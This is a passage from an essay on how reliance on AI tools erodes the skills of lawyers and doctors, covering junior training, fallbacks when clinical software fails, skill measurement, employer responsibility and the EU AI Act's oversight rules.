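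The juniors would pay to keep the better positions, but they have no savings, and banks won't lend to them because knowledge can't be repossessed. They can pay only with their labour, which AI has made less valuable. The best lawyer therefore has no reason to consider what the two lost juniors would have earned later.

AI could also improve matters by reducing the time the lawyer spends supervising each case. She might then take on three times as many cases and need six juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic version better, but the reports of graduates moving to smaller firms are anecdotal, and nobody has tracked where the affected juniors went. In the model, each junior becomes exactly as skilled as her mentor, but in practice a brilliant lawyer who never marks up a draft may pass on less than an ordinary one who does.

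### Cheaper ways to prepare

Keeping people in practice is one way to prepare for a failure, but Gan and Gan accept that it may not be needed. A clinic whose drug-risk program fails could use a second program, hold replies until the first one works again, or ask a pharmacist to check them. The patient with the sore knee can safely wait until tomorrow to hear about ibuprofen if someone tells her to take nothing in the meantime, but a patient with signs of a blood clot can't wait.

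The clinic could also accept more false alarms for the few days a failure lasts. In Gan and Gan's illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% roughly halves the skill needed to catch 90% of faults without the checker, from 8.31 units to 4.26.

A second program helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both use the same outdated drug guide, they will approve the same bad advice. They may also both overlook a missing warning about kidneys.

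Outside experts can be cheap because several clinics can share them. If ten clinics' programs fail at different times, one pharmacist may be able to help them all. If all ten use the same vendor, however, they will need her at the same time. Her fees also have to cover the practice she needs to stay good at the job, and someone has to train her replacement.

More seriously, delaying a reply or consulting an outside expert works only if the clinic knows that something has failed. Gan and Gan's calculations concern failures that people recognise, like a program that stops responding. The usual danger in delegated drafting is that everything seems to be working but the draft is faulty. No one will postpone a reply or phone a pharmacist about a draft that looks fine, so the doctor reading it needs enough skill to suspect a problem.

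Some skills may not be worth keeping. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that as AI presumably becomes more reliable, it will matter less that doctors have lost the skills of earlier generations. To decide whether to preserve a skill, it suggests asking how likely the AI is to fail and for how long, how important and urgent the procedure is, and what else doctors could do. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) argues that people should avoid losing fundamental skills, which it identifies by drawing on debates about what education is for. It accepts the use of a pocket calculator but objects to relying on a language model to write one's first academic essay.

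It seems reasonable for a reviewer to give up a skill if software performs it well and anyone can easily check the result. A lawyer loses little if she forgets how to format a citation, but much more if she no longer thinks to ask what the bakery's lease says about deductions, because nothing in an AI draft that overlooks clause 9 will remind her to look.

The problem may also be smaller than the models imply, since they assume that skill fades and then work out what follows. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that nobody has shown that AI is eroding skill formation across whole populations. AI companies can see millions of conversations but not what users could do without the AI. Experiments can measure that, but only on a much smaller scale. Fan proposes linking the two by asking users for permission to compare their conversations with their results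 on unaided tests. A firm could do this with its own reviewers to find out whether the skill loss it is paying to prevent is really happening.

### Responsibility and the law

It is fair to expect employers to bear much of the responsibility for maintaining professionals' skills, because employers decide how much time professionals have, which software they use and whether anyone tests them. Some professionals will keep up their skills on their own, but this is hard for a doctor who has half a minute per message and whose manager counts how many she answers. She also can't easily tell that her skill is fading.

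Clients could pay too, if they could tell which firms keep their lawyers able to work without AI. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 model by Andreas Bauer in which professionals who preserve this ability can use it, together with their legal liability, to show clients that they are competent. A firm might, for instance, publish its lawyers' results on unaided tests, though clients would learn little from them if each firm could write its own test.

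A rule binding every firm would stop competitors from undercutting those that pay for practice. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its oversight requirements cover only "high-risk" systems, which probably don't include an ordinary drafting assistant in a law firm. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

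These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

When the duties take effect, a hospital will have to put a competent person in charge of overseeing such a system. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how that person should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they could manage when an automated tool is unavailable. A hospital might appoint a highly qualified doctor who hasn't worked without the software for five years. The American rules for reactor operators address both questions by requiring operators to work shifts and take regular tests.
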